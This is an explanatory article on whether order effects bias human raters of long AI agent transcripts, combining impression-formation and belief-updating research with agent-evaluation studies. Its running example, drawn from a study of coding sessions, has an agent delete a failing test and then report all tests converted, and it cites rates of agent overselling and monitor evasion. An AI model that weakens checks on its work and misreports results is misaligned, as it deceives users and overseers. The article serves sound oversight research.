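# Order Effects When People Rate Long AI Agent Transcripts

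## What do raters of agent transcripts do, and what would count as an order effect?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the results and chooses its next action. Each run leaves a transcript (also called a trace, trajectory or log), which records in order the instructions, the agent's reasoning and actions, the tools' outputs and the agent's final report. Raters judge agents by reading these transcripts, and often give one score or verdict for the whole run, called a whole-transcript rating.

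Psychologists have long known that people can draw different conclusions from the same facts presented in a different order. For transcripts, the worrying hypothesis is that a good beginning leads readers to miss or excuse misbehaviour near the end. Readers might just as well give the ending too much weight because it is freshest in memory, or overlook a fault wherever it appears.

### What a transcript contains

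Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, a benchmark built from the runs of web-browsing agents, write a transcript as a sequence:

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

Here oᵢ is what the agent observes at time i (such as the state of a web page), rᵢ is the reasoning it writes down and aᵢ is the action it takes. A step is one action or message together with its result. Many logs also contain time stamps, token counts and error codes, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from British and American government institutes and several research groups.

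Agent transcripts vary greatly in length. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones and computers, collected runs of a dozen to a hundred steps. Ordinary programming sessions are often longer. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, with an average of roughly 110 tool calls per session. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single, much longer run in which an agent tried to write a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and the run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

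The type of step also changes over the course of a transcript. Baumann and colleagues found that after a user's request, coding agents typically start by reading and searching files, then move on to editing and building. The last tool calls are most often version-control commands that commit or push the result. So if raters judge late steps more harshly in ordinary transcripts, that alone isn't evidence of an order effect, because late steps are also where the agent changes and ships things.

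### Who reads transcripts, and how they label them

Some readers label transcripts for a benchmark. Others check whether a test of an agent worked as intended, or what the agent did on the way to its score. As Pilditch and colleagues point out, a final score does not show discarded strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. These are much of what a safety reviewer looks for. Human readers also check model judges, the language models that rate or flag transcripts automatically. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) had contractors and staff review 2,690 agent runs by hand to get trustworthy labels for testing its automatic monitors.

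AgentRewardBench is a simple example of whole-transcript labelling. Six experts on web agents labelled 1,302 runs, using an interface that displayed the goal and then the screenshot, action and agent's reasoning for every step. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each run: did the actions achieve the goal, did the agent do anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, and did it loop through actions without making progress? The annotators settled doubtful cases by discussion. A second annotator labelled part of the collection and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases.

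The OSReward procedure required more work from annotators. They had to go through every screenshot, thought and action on a site that replayed the run step by step before giving a verdict, and they had to write down their reasons. Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 runs and were unanimous on 75%. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 runs together and decided by deliberation rather than by counting votes. The team threw out 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019 (440 successes and 579 failures). The whole process took roughly 800 human hours. That is an average of at most about 14 minutes for each of the three readings per run, since the total includes the senior review and a later re-check of hard cases.

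Sun and colleagues' re-check gives some idea of how much careful readers miss. They reviewed 373 candidate hard cases, many with records that looked like those of completed tasks, and corrected 18 wrong verdicts. They do not report where in the runs the missed problems occurred.

Agreement statistics cannot show whether there is an order effect either. If all three annotators watch a run from first step to last and tend to forgive late faults, their verdicts shift in the same direction, which looks like consensus and can even raise agreement.

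Most reviewers have far less time than the OSReward annotators. Pilditch and colleagues describe a "human attention bottleneck", in which reading hundreds or thousands of pages takes scarce expertise and requires connecting events that are far apart. Dubois and colleagues accept that nobody can read everything in a large collection. They advise reading some transcripts in full and suggest that it can be useful to look at only the start and end of others. That is a sensible way to become familiar with the data, but a reader who skips the middle of a transcript will miss any fault there, even if order has no effect on their judgment.

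### A running example

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 coding sessions for the AI research organisation Transluce, describes an agent assigned to update a project's integration tests (tests of how parts of a program work together). When one test kept failing, the agent removed it, noting in its reasoning that it had done so and that "most of the core functionality remains intact". It then sent the user a summary with a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

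Suppose the run has 40 steps. The agent works carefully through step 35, deletes the failing test at step 36, and misleadingly reports at step 40 that it has converted all the tests. Only the step numbers and the careful beginning are invented. How should a rater score this run, and would the score change if the deletion had come at step 4?

Zhang measured overselling, where the agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. The running example contains both, since deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code is a standard form of evasion. Misconduct counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, and severe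 overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%.

When the much more common milder cases are included, Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and monitor evasion in 14.7%. A model judged the sessions against a written rubric, a second model argued against every severe verdict, and people spot-checked the results. The rates also depend on whose sessions are in the sample. One user, whose instructions contained explicit review rules, accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases. The figure of about 2% for each severe behaviour is therefore fair for this collection but can't be reliably applied to coding agents in general.

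A high rating for such a session isn't necessarily a mistake, because a run can do most of what the user asked and still misreport one test. Baumann and colleagues had two people rate each of 100 sessions for overall success on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 78.3. How much the deletion should lower the score, if at all, depends on what the scale measures.

### Defining an order effect

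Suppose one group of readers sees the run with the deletion late, and a comparable group sees the same material with the deletion early. Let R(late) and R(early) be the two groups' mean ratings. The order effect is the difference:

D = R(late) − R(early)

The definition uses group means because a person's first reading of a transcript affects their second, and because raters differ from one another.

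In a primacy effect, early material influences the final judgment more than equally informative late material, so the good opening counts for more than the bad ending and D is positive. In a recency effect, late material has more influence and D is negative. For example, a run might have one half worth 90 points and one worth 20, and a reader might give the first half 60% of the weight and the second half 40%. The rating is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62 with the good half first and 48 with the bad half first. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the weights, since equal weights would give 55 in either order.

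The reason to expect no difference comes from probability theory. Let a reader be weighing whether an agent is trustworthy, and let L₁ and L₂ say how strongly two independent pieces of evidence favour that conclusion. By Bayes' rule,

final odds = initial odds × L₁ × L₂

and the product is the same whichever piece comes first. (For pieces that depend on each other the formula is longer, but the order in which the reader learns them still drops out.) *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) accordingly treats order effects as departures from "Bayesian path independence", and credits the classic work on primacy and recency to the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn.

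*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) shows one way the order of evidence can affect a conclusion. The reasoner it describes holds several candidate models of the world, drops those that make the first evidence too unlikely, and updates only the rest. Early evidence then has a disproportionate effect, because it determines which models remain when later evidence arrives. A rater would be doing something similar if they concluded after ten tidy steps that the agent does not cut corners, and never reconsidered.

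*First Impressions* (2026) measured an order effect in online shopping. Participants saw an AI-written summary either before or after users' reviews, and the study measured how closely their own judgments aligned with what they had read. Alignment was greater when the summary came first, by 0.250 (standard error 0.050) for attitudes and 0.221 (standard error 0.049) for the intention to buy. But in separate analyses of each source, only the summary had more influence when it came first. The reviews had the same influence in either position. So it may be too coarse to say that readers are influenced more by what they read first, since an order effect can apply to one kind of material and not another. An agent's confident claims about its work and the raw output of its tools might well differ in this way, though a shopping study cannot show that they do.

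### Missed and discounted misbehaviour

If the deletion at step 36 barely lowers the rating, the reader may not have noticed it. This is missed misbehaviour. The deletion is easy to miss because it follows a long stretch of routine work and the final report gives no hint that anything is gone. To catch the false claim at step 40, the reader has to remember the deletion or go back and look for it. Transluce found such "lying by omission" hard to spot even with large model judges, because it meant checking the entire transcript.

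The reader may instead have noticed the deletion but reasoned that it was one test out of many and the rest of the work was careful, and so taken off two points. If the deletion deserved a larger deduction, this is a case of discounted misbehaviour.

The mean rating cannot tell these apart. Let p be the share of readers who notice the fault and d the average number of points that those readers take off. The mean drop is then

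mean drop = p × d

The mean score falls by 20 points whether half the readers notice the fault and take off 40 or all of them notice it and take off 20. The two cases need very different remedies. Readers who miss the fault need help finding it, such as more time, a flag at step 36, or perhaps a separate rating for each stretch of the run. Readers who notice the fault but discount it need a rule about how much it counts. To tell the cases apart, researchers must ask readers which faults they saw as well as what score they gave, though a reader may notice the fault at step 36 and forget it by the end.

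This also complicates the definition of primacy. A positive D could mean that the good opening influenced how the reader judged the deletion. It could also mean that the reader's attention had flagged by step 36, in which case a dull or clumsy opening would have had the same result.

### When order should matter

The order of an agent's actions often changes what they accomplish. An agent that backs up a database and then deletes a table has done something quite different from one that deletes the table first, even though both take the same two actions. A late action can be worse because no later step undoes the damage, or better because it repairs an earlier mistake.

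Rating rules differ in how they treat a fault that the agent later repairs. For successful runs, Sun and colleagues have annotators score whether the agent kept to what the user wanted. An agent that puts an unwanted item in the shopping cart but removes it before the end can get half marks, while a clear violation with a lasting effect gets zero. Under the Transluce rubrics, the judge rates a session at its worst point, so a later correction or apology does not erase a false claim. Order can still affect severity under these rubrics, because breaking a rule counts as more flagrant if the agent has already acknowledged it.

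A difference between two orders is therefore a bias only so far as the content fails to justify it. If J is the difference that the rating rule itself calls for, then

bias = D − J

J is usually the hard part, because moving an event in a transcript tends to change its meaning. Deleting a test at step 4 might mean that every later test run used a weakened set of tests, which is arguably worse than deleting it at step 36.

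The running example can avoid the problem if the agent converts nine independent test files, taking four steps for each, and uses the last four steps to run the remaining tests and write its report. The deletion at step 36 is then its last step on the ninth file. If the agent converts that file first, the deletion moves to step 4, but the finished code, the missing test and the false report stay the same. Neither the OSReward rule about lasting effects nor the Transluce rule about the worst point is a reason to score the two versions differently, so J is zero and any reliable gap between their mean ratings is bias.

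## Why can a first impression outweigh later evidence?

The idea that a good opening will protect an agent's rating comes largely from experiments in which people judged strangers from short descriptions. Many of these experiments found that early information influenced judgments more than later information, though the effect was often small and sometimes absent. Psychologists also disagree about the cause, and which remedy would help transcript raters depends on the cause.

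### Asch's trait lists

In *Forming impressions of personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch told 34 people that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, then asked them to describe that person. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second group described someone whose difficulties held back his abilities. The first group tended to see impulsiveness and a critical nature as merits, and the second group tended to see them as faults.

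Asch then had 24 new people respond to both orders, starting with "envious". Fourteen said their impression changed and ten said it did not. Some of the ten said they had waited until the end of the list to make up their minds, so people don't always form an impression from the first words, even when the list has only six.

Asch also used the list "intelligent, skillful, industrious, determined, practical, cautious, evasive", which is closer to the running example because a single dubious trait comes abruptly at the end. This order still tended to produce more favourable impressions than the reverse, but the result was less clear. One listener said of "evasive" that "in my first impression it was left out completely", while another said that it "changed my entire idea of the person". If raters of transcripts split like this over a late deletion, the mean rating could look unremarkable even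 though few raters gave a score close to it.

Norman Anderson measured the size of the effect in 1965. According to the university psychology course *PSY 333*, people read a list of nine traits and rated from 1 to 8 how well they would get on with the person described. The list included a block of three very favourable traits. Ratings were highest when this block came first and fell by about one point in total as it moved towards the end. When Anderson instead moved three unfavourable traits through a favourable list, ratings were lower if the unfavourable traits came first.

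In *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, Sullivan (2019) tested the effect again with descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious" and the same words reversed. FORRT's replication record, *Forming impressions of personality*, quotes the result as support for "a small primacy effect". It also lists a failed replication of Asch, but that study tested his claim that warmth has a special influence on impressions, not the effect of order.

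A small order effect may be hard to detect when only one item is inconsistent with the rest. In *Valence and position of inconsistent information in impression formation* (1981), students rated a person from a description that was all favourable or all unfavourable except for one statement at the beginning, middle or end. The statement's position made no significant difference, although the trend was consistently towards primacy. A transcript with one deletion in it has the same layout, so this result gives little reason to expect a large order effect there.

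People rating transcripts also see behaviour, whereas Asch's listeners heard someone else's summary of a character. The Bonn Institute, a journalism organisation, describes an experiment in which people watched someone answer test questions. They rated a person who started well and got worse as considerably more intelligent than one who started badly and improved. The researchers had expected the person who improved to make the better impression.

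*There Is No Primacy Effect in Interpersonal Perception* (Wiedenroth, Wessels and Leising, 2020) reports a different result, based on much more material. Its 1,395 participants judged videotaped behaviour of 200 people across ten situations. The researchers had expected primacy, but judgments from the later situations were more closely associated with the overall impression. They call this an acquaintance effect. A long transcript seems more like these videos than like a list of adjectives, since it also gives the observer a lot of varied behaviour to learn from.

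### Lund's law of primacy

Cohen's survey of persuasion research, *The Communication* (1964), reports that in 1925 Lund had an instructor present both sides of an issue to college students. The side presented first was more persuasive, and Lund argued for a general law of primacy.

Hovland and Mandell tested Lund's law of primacy and found that it did not hold. They gave half of their participants the arguments in favour first and the other half the arguments against, with a questionnaire after each side. Some groups showed primacy, but most showed recency. Hovland and Mandell speculated that Lund had found primacy because his students were more motivated to learn the first side, or felt committed to the opinion they gave after it.

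Later work that Cohen describes supports the idea that commitment helps a first impression last. Participants heard one side of an issue without knowing that the other would follow. Half then wrote their opinions for publication and half wrote them anonymously. The second side changed fewer minds among those who expected publication, but writing anonymously did not give the first side an advantage. A reviewer who tells colleagues halfway through a transcript that the agent is doing well might similarly be less likely to change their mind, while a private note would carry less of this risk.

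### Four explanations

The explanations are easier to compare if the rating is written as a weighted average:

rating = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is how favourable item i seems, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

If attention fades, later items get less weight, regardless of what they contain or how good the opening was. Suppose a reader of the running example would give 90 points to each of the eight properly converted files and 10 to the file with the deleted test. With equal weights, the rating is 81.1. If the ninth file gets half the weight of each of the others, the rating is 85.3 when the deletion is in that file and 80.6 when it is in the first.

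Asch thought that early traits change the meaning of later ones, because listeners interpret what follows to fit the direction set by the first words. In the formula, this means the weight of a late item stays the same but its value s changes. After 35 careful steps, a reader might see the deletion as a sensible decision about a redundant test, but after a careless start they might see it as cheating.

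Asch's evidence included an experiment in which people gave synonyms for "calm" and "strong". After "kind, wise, honest", their synonyms for "strong" included "fearless" and "helpful". After "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous", they included "ruthless" and "overbearing". But the two groups heard different traits, so this shows an effect of context, not order. People who already disliked the character might also have chosen harsher synonyms even if they had understood the word the same way when they heard it.

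Under the discounting explanation, the reader understands that the deletion is bad but gives it less weight because it clashes with everything before it. They might dismiss it as a lapse by a careful agent. If the agent had been careless at the start, the deletion would be consistent with its earlier behavior, and the reader would give it full weight.

A reader may also look for confirmation of their first view. For example, a reader who has decided that the agent is careful might accept the tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" at step 40 without reopening the ninth file to check. Trait lists are a poor test of this because listeners hear each word once and have nothing to search. Transcript readers choose what to reread, so looking for confirmation could affect their ratings more.

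### Experiments that separate the explanations

If fading attention causes primacy, making people attend to every item should remove it. Hendrick and Costantini tested this in 1970 by having people say each trait aloud, and found recency instead of primacy. They also varied how strongly the traits conflicted, which made no difference to primacy, although it should have if discounting were the cause. The switch to recency is also hard to explain by change of meaning, since people who say "envious" aloud have still heard "intelligent" first.

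Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, gave 80 undergraduates four pieces of information about each of several people. Participants who rated the person after every item were influenced most by the latest one, even when they did arithmetic or another task between items. Those who gave a single rating at the end were influenced slightly more by earlier items, an effect called primacy. The belief-adjustment model, an account of how people revise opinions, predicts this kind of difference. The slight primacy appeared whether or not participants also had to recall the items after their single rating. If expecting a recall test makes people pay attention, fading attention cannot easily explain this primacy.

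Cohen also describes experiments by Luchins that show how easily primacy can disappear. Luchins wrote one block of text that made a person seem introverted and another that made the same person seem extroverted. The first block normally had much more influence, but the second had more when Luchins warned readers beforehand that first impressions can mislead. The second block also had more influence when a warning came between the blocks. Arithmetic problems between them had the same effect, but more weakly. A warning might improve attention or persuade readers to suspend judgment, so the warning results don't show why primacy disappeared. The arithmetic contained no advice, which suggests that a break can be enough to remove primacy.

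In one experiment, Asch presented "intelligent, industrious, impulsive" and "critical, stubborn, envious" to 52 listeners as descriptions of two different people, then told them that both lists described the same person. Thirty-two had difficulty forming a combined impression, compared with 9 of 24 who had heard all six traits as one list. Asch thought the listeners had developed a separate impression from each half, so they could no longer absorb the later traits into the earlier impression. Fresh attention to the second list might also have contributed.

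Evidence from a mock trial counts against confirmation as the explanation. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, jurors who saw only the evidence of guilt in the first half leaned strongly towards conviction at that point. The researchers expected these leanings to harden. After the remaining evidence, however, 32% of these jurors voted to convict, compared with 40% of those who saw a balanced presentation. Stating their leaning at the halfway point may have made the later evidence more influential, as repeated ratings did in the study by Dreben and colleagues.

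Sullivan tested another possible explanation, that listeners expect a speaker to mention the most important things first, and found no evidence for it. It would hardly apply to transcripts anyway, because a log lists steps in the order they happened, not in order of importance.

Fading attention is the best-supported explanation for primacy in trait lists. It is also plausible for transcripts, which take far longer to read than six adjectives. But readers of a transcript have more material they can use to excuse a fault, including the agent's own reasoning, and none of these experiments tested the effect of that material.

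### Primacy in memory and numerical anchoring

People recalling a list usually remember the first and last items better than the middle ones, a pattern psychologists call the serial-position curve. A common explanation is that people rehearse the early items more often and that the last ones are still fresh in memory. The advantage for early items is also called primacy, but it concerns what people remember, not how they judge.

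Dreben and colleagues found the usual U-shaped recall curve in every group, including those whose ratings showed recency. An item's influence on the rating had little relation to whether people recalled it. According to the dissertation *Affect and Memory*, several other studies found primacy in people's impressions alongside recency in their recall. So a rater may be able to describe the deletion at step 36 without having given it proper weight, or may have taken off points when they read it and then forgotten it.

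Numerical anchoring is different again, because the anchor can be a number with no bearing on the answer. In a classic demonstration, people spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Those who saw the lower number gave lower estimates. Any influence from the wheel was a mistake, whereas "intelligent" in Asch's study is real evidence about a person, and the only possible mistake is to give it too much weight. PSY 333 nevertheless treats Asch's result as the same process, with the first trait as the anchor.

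Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested whether an anchor's position matters. Their paper is mainly about language models, but it includes two human experiments. In the first, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi and the top speed of a penguin. They saw a number that was clearly too high or too low either before or after some background information. The measure was

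anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

so a lower index means that the estimate stayed closer to the anchor. The mean was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. Wu and colleagues point out that recency would have produced the opposite pattern, because an anchor shown after the background is the last thing people see before answering.

Wu and colleagues report an effect size d (the difference between the means in standard deviations) of 0.52, which does not fit their other figures. With groups of about equal size, their t value of 6.42 implies a d of about 0.76, and their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79. The direction of the result does not change, but they present 0.52 as confirming their theoretical prediction of 0.35 to 0.55, and the recalculated values fall outside that range.

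In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The early anchor's advantage was greater with six digits to remember (p = 0.003 for the interaction). It was also greater among people with less working memory, the capacity to hold and use information briefly (d = 0.61 in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest). An overloaded reviewer might likewise depend more on what came first, but estimating a penguin's speed is very different from judging an agent's conduct over 40 steps. The closest parallel in transcript review would be seeing a number, such as a test pass rate or a colleague's score, before starting to read.

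## What decides whether early or late evidence wins?

Experiments on very similar judgments have found primacy in some cases and recency in others. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, a single formula meant to explain both. In the model, the result depends on when people state their opinion, how complex the material is and how many pieces of evidence there are. Later experiments fit the model fairly well when people give an opinion after every piece of evidence, but the results are much more mixed when they give one opinion at the end, as most transcript raters do.

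### Averaging and adjusting

Norman Anderson, who measured the size of Asch's effect, treated a rating as an average of all the items and of the opinion the reader held before starting. This is his weighted-average rule:

rating = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s₀ is the starting opinion and w₀ is its weight. Suppose a reader starts at a neutral 50 and gives that opinion and each segment equal weight. One segment worth 90 brings the rating to 70, and eight such segments bring it to 85.6. A longer record of equally good work therefore gets a higher rating, even with no order effect.

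The rule does not explain where the weights come from. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, linked averaging to an adjustment process in which people keep a running opinion and move it part of the way towards each new item. The order effect then depends on how far they move it each time. To reach a plain average, readers have to move their opinion halfway towards the second item, a third of the way towards the third and a twentieth of the way towards the twentieth.

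Readers whose moves stay larger than this will show recency. For example, if a reader's rating always moves a fifth of the way toward the newest segment's value, the last of 20 segments gets 20% of the weight and the first gets 1.4%. Readers whose moves shrink too quickly will show primacy.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's formula for one adjustment is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

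Sₖ₋₁ is the reader's opinion before the kth piece of evidence and Sₖ is the opinion after it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is xₖ, and s(xₖ) is how favourable it seems to the reader. R is the reference point the reader compares the evidence with, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

The reference point, R, depends on the task. In an evaluation task, the reader judges whether a claim is true, such as "this agent behaves honestly". Evidence counts for or against the claim, so s(xₖ) ranges from −1 to +1 and R is 0. In an estimation task, the reader rates something on a scale, such as the overall quality of the agent's work. Then s(xₖ) ranges from 0 to 1 and R is the current opinion, Sₖ₋₁.

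This difference matters for segments that are acceptable but ordinary. If a reader's opinion is at 0.9, such a segment slightly strengthens their belief that the agent is honest. But if they rate the segment's quality at 0.6, it lowers their overall quality rating.

Readers can also have higher standards than R = 0 implies. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes a variant of the model in which R is the lowest strength of evidence a reader finds acceptable, so weak evidence for a claim can reduce belief in it. A reviewer who expects an agent to rerun the tests after every change might rate the agent lower after a segment that is merely harmless.

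The weight depends on the reader's current opinion:

- for evidence below the reference point, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁
- for evidence above it, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)

The numbers α and β, each between 0 and 1, are the reader's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Negative evidence lowers an opinion more when it starts high, and positive evidence raises it more when it starts low. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues likewise describe, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, how disconfirming information has more impact when the anchor, or prior opinion, is larger.

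To see what this does, take an evaluation task with a starting opinion of 0.5 and full sensitivity (α = β = 1). The reader sees one good segment worth +0.6 and one bad segment worth −0.6. With the good segment first:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32

With the bad segment first:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2
0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The order effect D is 0.32 − 0.68 = −0.36, which is recency. After the good opening, the fault lowers the opinion by 0.48, whereas it would have lowered it by only 0.30 from the neutral starting point.

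The size of this gap works out to α × β × (strength of the good item) × (strength of the bad item), whatever the starting opinion, so it should grow as the two items become more extreme. Consistent with this, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence conflicted, and more of it when the items were further apart in subjective value. The recency persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Professional experience does not seem to remove it either, since *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reports it among auditors, whose job is to weigh a sequence of records. Accounting researchers went on to use the model widely, and *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews their studies.

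*Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) notes that the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. Two good segments worth +0.2 and +0.6 take a reader from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order, because each one closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. This holds only for evaluation tasks. A reader estimating quality moves towards the latest segment, so order can matter even between two good segments.

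### How a long series can produce primacy

Hogarth and Einhorn also proposed that people become less sensitive to new evidence as a series goes on, because they get tired and because each new item is a smaller part of everything they have seen. The formula represents this drop in sensitivity as a decrease in α and β.

In this example, a run has 20 segments, of which 19 are mildly good (+0.2) and one is bad (−0.6). The reader again starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. The table shows the final opinion when the bad segment comes second or nineteenth, for three invented rates of decline.

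| Sensitivity lost per segment | Bad segment second | Bad segment nineteenth | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.517 | −0.469 |
| 10% | 0.830 | 0.840 | +0.010 |
| 20% | 0.642 | 0.816 | +0.174 |

If the reader's sensitivity stays constant, recency is very strong, because eighteen good segments follow the early fault and undo nearly all of its effect, while only one follows the late fault. If sensitivity instead falls by 20% per segment, the reader has less than 2% of it left by the nineteenth segment, and the late fault lowers their opinion by less than 0.01.

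At a 10% loss, the two tendencies nearly cancel out, so an experiment with such readers would find almost no order effect, even though they have lost 85% of their sensitivity by the nineteenth segment. A D close to zero therefore would not prove that readers were still paying proper attention at the end.

In the bottom row, the late fault counts for little because of fading attention, not because the segments before it were good.

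### Which prediction applies to a transcript?

People can give an updated opinion after each piece of evidence (a step-by-step response) or one opinion after seeing everything (an end-of-sequence response). Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on this response mode, the length of the series, and complexity, which increases when the individual items are long or the task is unfamiliar.

| Task | Opinion after each item | One opinion at the end |
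|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Pull towards primacy | Pull towards primacy |

A person who answers only at the end of a short, simple series can adjust their opinion once for all the evidence together. The first item gets extra weight if it sets the opinion they adjust from. With complex material, a single adjustment takes too much memory and effort, so Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to adjust item by item even though nobody had asked them to, which brings recency back. In a long series, declining sensitivity creates the "pull towards primacy", which may or may not outweigh the recency, as the 20-segment example shows.

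Their paper counts a series of 2 to 12 items as short and one of 17 or more as long. A whole-transcript rating is an end-of-sequence response to complex material, but the same transcript and rating question can lead to opposite predictions depending on what counts as an item. Counted as 40 steps, the running example is a long series, which implies a pull towards primacy. But a reader who thinks of it as nine test files has a short series, for which the model predicts recency.

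The response mode isn't certain either. The OSReward annotators gave one verdict per run, but they had to go through the run step by step and could easily have formed an opinion before they finished. Transcript readers probably differ in when they make up their minds, as Asch's listeners did, and those who keep a running opinion are in effect responding step by step in private.

### Tests with courtroom evidence

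Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, compared the two response modes using complex material. Their 159 participants read about a criminal case similar to that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder convictions judges later overturned. Participants saw four pieces of prosecution evidence either before or after four pieces of defence evidence. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece. This group's final estimates showed a clear recency effect, averaging 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence came last.

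The other group gave an estimate only after each complete set of four, and order made no significant difference to their final estimates or verdicts. The model instead predicts recency for complex material in both response modes. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants fitted the evidence into one coherent story, so its order mattered less. However, the group stated an opinion halfway through, so this was not a pure end-of-sequence response.

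In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The average estimate of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, and the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the reported t value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency.

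Qiao and Lagnado also asked the step-by-step participants in the first experiment how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what their next estimate should be. At each stage, the actual estimates did not differ significantly from the calculated ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order if the strength of each piece stays the same, so the recency effect probably arose because a piece's perceived strength depended on when participants saw it. Someone reading a transcript might similarly see the deletion of a test as stronger evidence of dishonesty when it comes late, and then reason logically from that judgment.

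Both experiments moved whole blocks of evidence, but the running example contains one serious fault. Qiao and Lagnado cite a closer parallel, a 2005 study by Costabile and Klein in which either the first or the last witness presented a single critical piece of incriminating evidence. Participants gave more guilty verdicts when it came from the last witness.

### Tests with coloured beads

Nobody knows how strong each piece of courtroom evidence ought to be. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, avoided this problem by using beads. Participants knew that a hidden box contained either mostly blue or mostly green beads, and they knew the exact proportions. They saw eight beads, one at a time, and estimated how likely each box was before the first bead and after every bead. Accurate answers made them more likely to keep their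 full payment.

The researchers arranged the beads in pairs of mirror-image sequences. A front-loaded sequence had more beads of the box's main colour in the first half, and its back-loaded partner had the same beads in reverse order. An ideal reasoner would finish with the same belief after either. The 151 participants in the first study were more confident of the right box after back-loaded sequences, and the difference grew as the sequences became more lopsided. A second study replicated the result.

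Ashinoff and colleagues explain this recency as neglect of prior belief. Their model uses the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(new belief) = ω₁ × logit(old belief) + ω₂ × logit(evidence)

If ω₁ is 1, each bead keeps its full influence and order has no effect. If ω₁ is less than 1, each new bead weakens the influence of all earlier ones. At 0.88, the value in the researchers' simulation, the first of eight beads has 41% of the last one's influence by the end (0.88⁷ ≈ 0.41). Participants' fitted values tended to be below 1, and people with lower values showed stronger recency.

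Ashinoff and colleagues think this happens because people have only an imprecise sense of their own earlier belief and sensibly give it less weight. Forgetting the beads cannot easily explain it, because a record of every bead stayed on the screen. In support of their explanation, participants with lower ω₁ also gave more variable answers when they saw identical stretches of beads again. If the same is true of transcript readers, being able to scroll back to step 4 would not be enough to prevent recency, because they would also need to remember what they had concluded from it.

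Tiredness could then favor early evidence by making a reader less responsive to new evidence, as Hogarth and Einhorn supposed, or favor late evidence by making the reader less sure of what they thought earlier.

The participants stated a belief after every bead, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about whole-transcript ratings. Ashinoff and colleagues point out that their model can explain why recency is less common when people answer only at the end, if people update their beliefs only when asked for them. If so, interim ratings could create recency that a single final rating would not have. But that assumption seems doubtful for a transcript that takes 15 minutes to read.

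### Tests with longer series

*Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) used a series that counts as long by Hogarth and Einhorn's standard. Its 186 participants imagined taking a medicine and learned from 24 events whether it caused a side effect. For some, the medicine had no effect in the first 12 events and a strong effect in the last 12. For the others, the strong half came first. Everyone did a short version, with about 15 seconds between events, and a long version on their phones, with one event a day for 24 days.

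Participants then judged the medicine in five ways, including how strongly it worsened the side effect and whether they would continue to take it. The short version produced no significant order effects. In the long version, four of the five measures showed recency, with effect sizes between 0.33 and 0.52 standard deviations, and none showed primacy.

The largest of these effects appeared when participants gave their average assessment "over all 24 days", so explicitly asking them to consider every day did not remove the recency effect. Participants in both versions could say that the medicine's effect had changed between the beginning and the end, so the recency effect was not due to a failure to notice the change.

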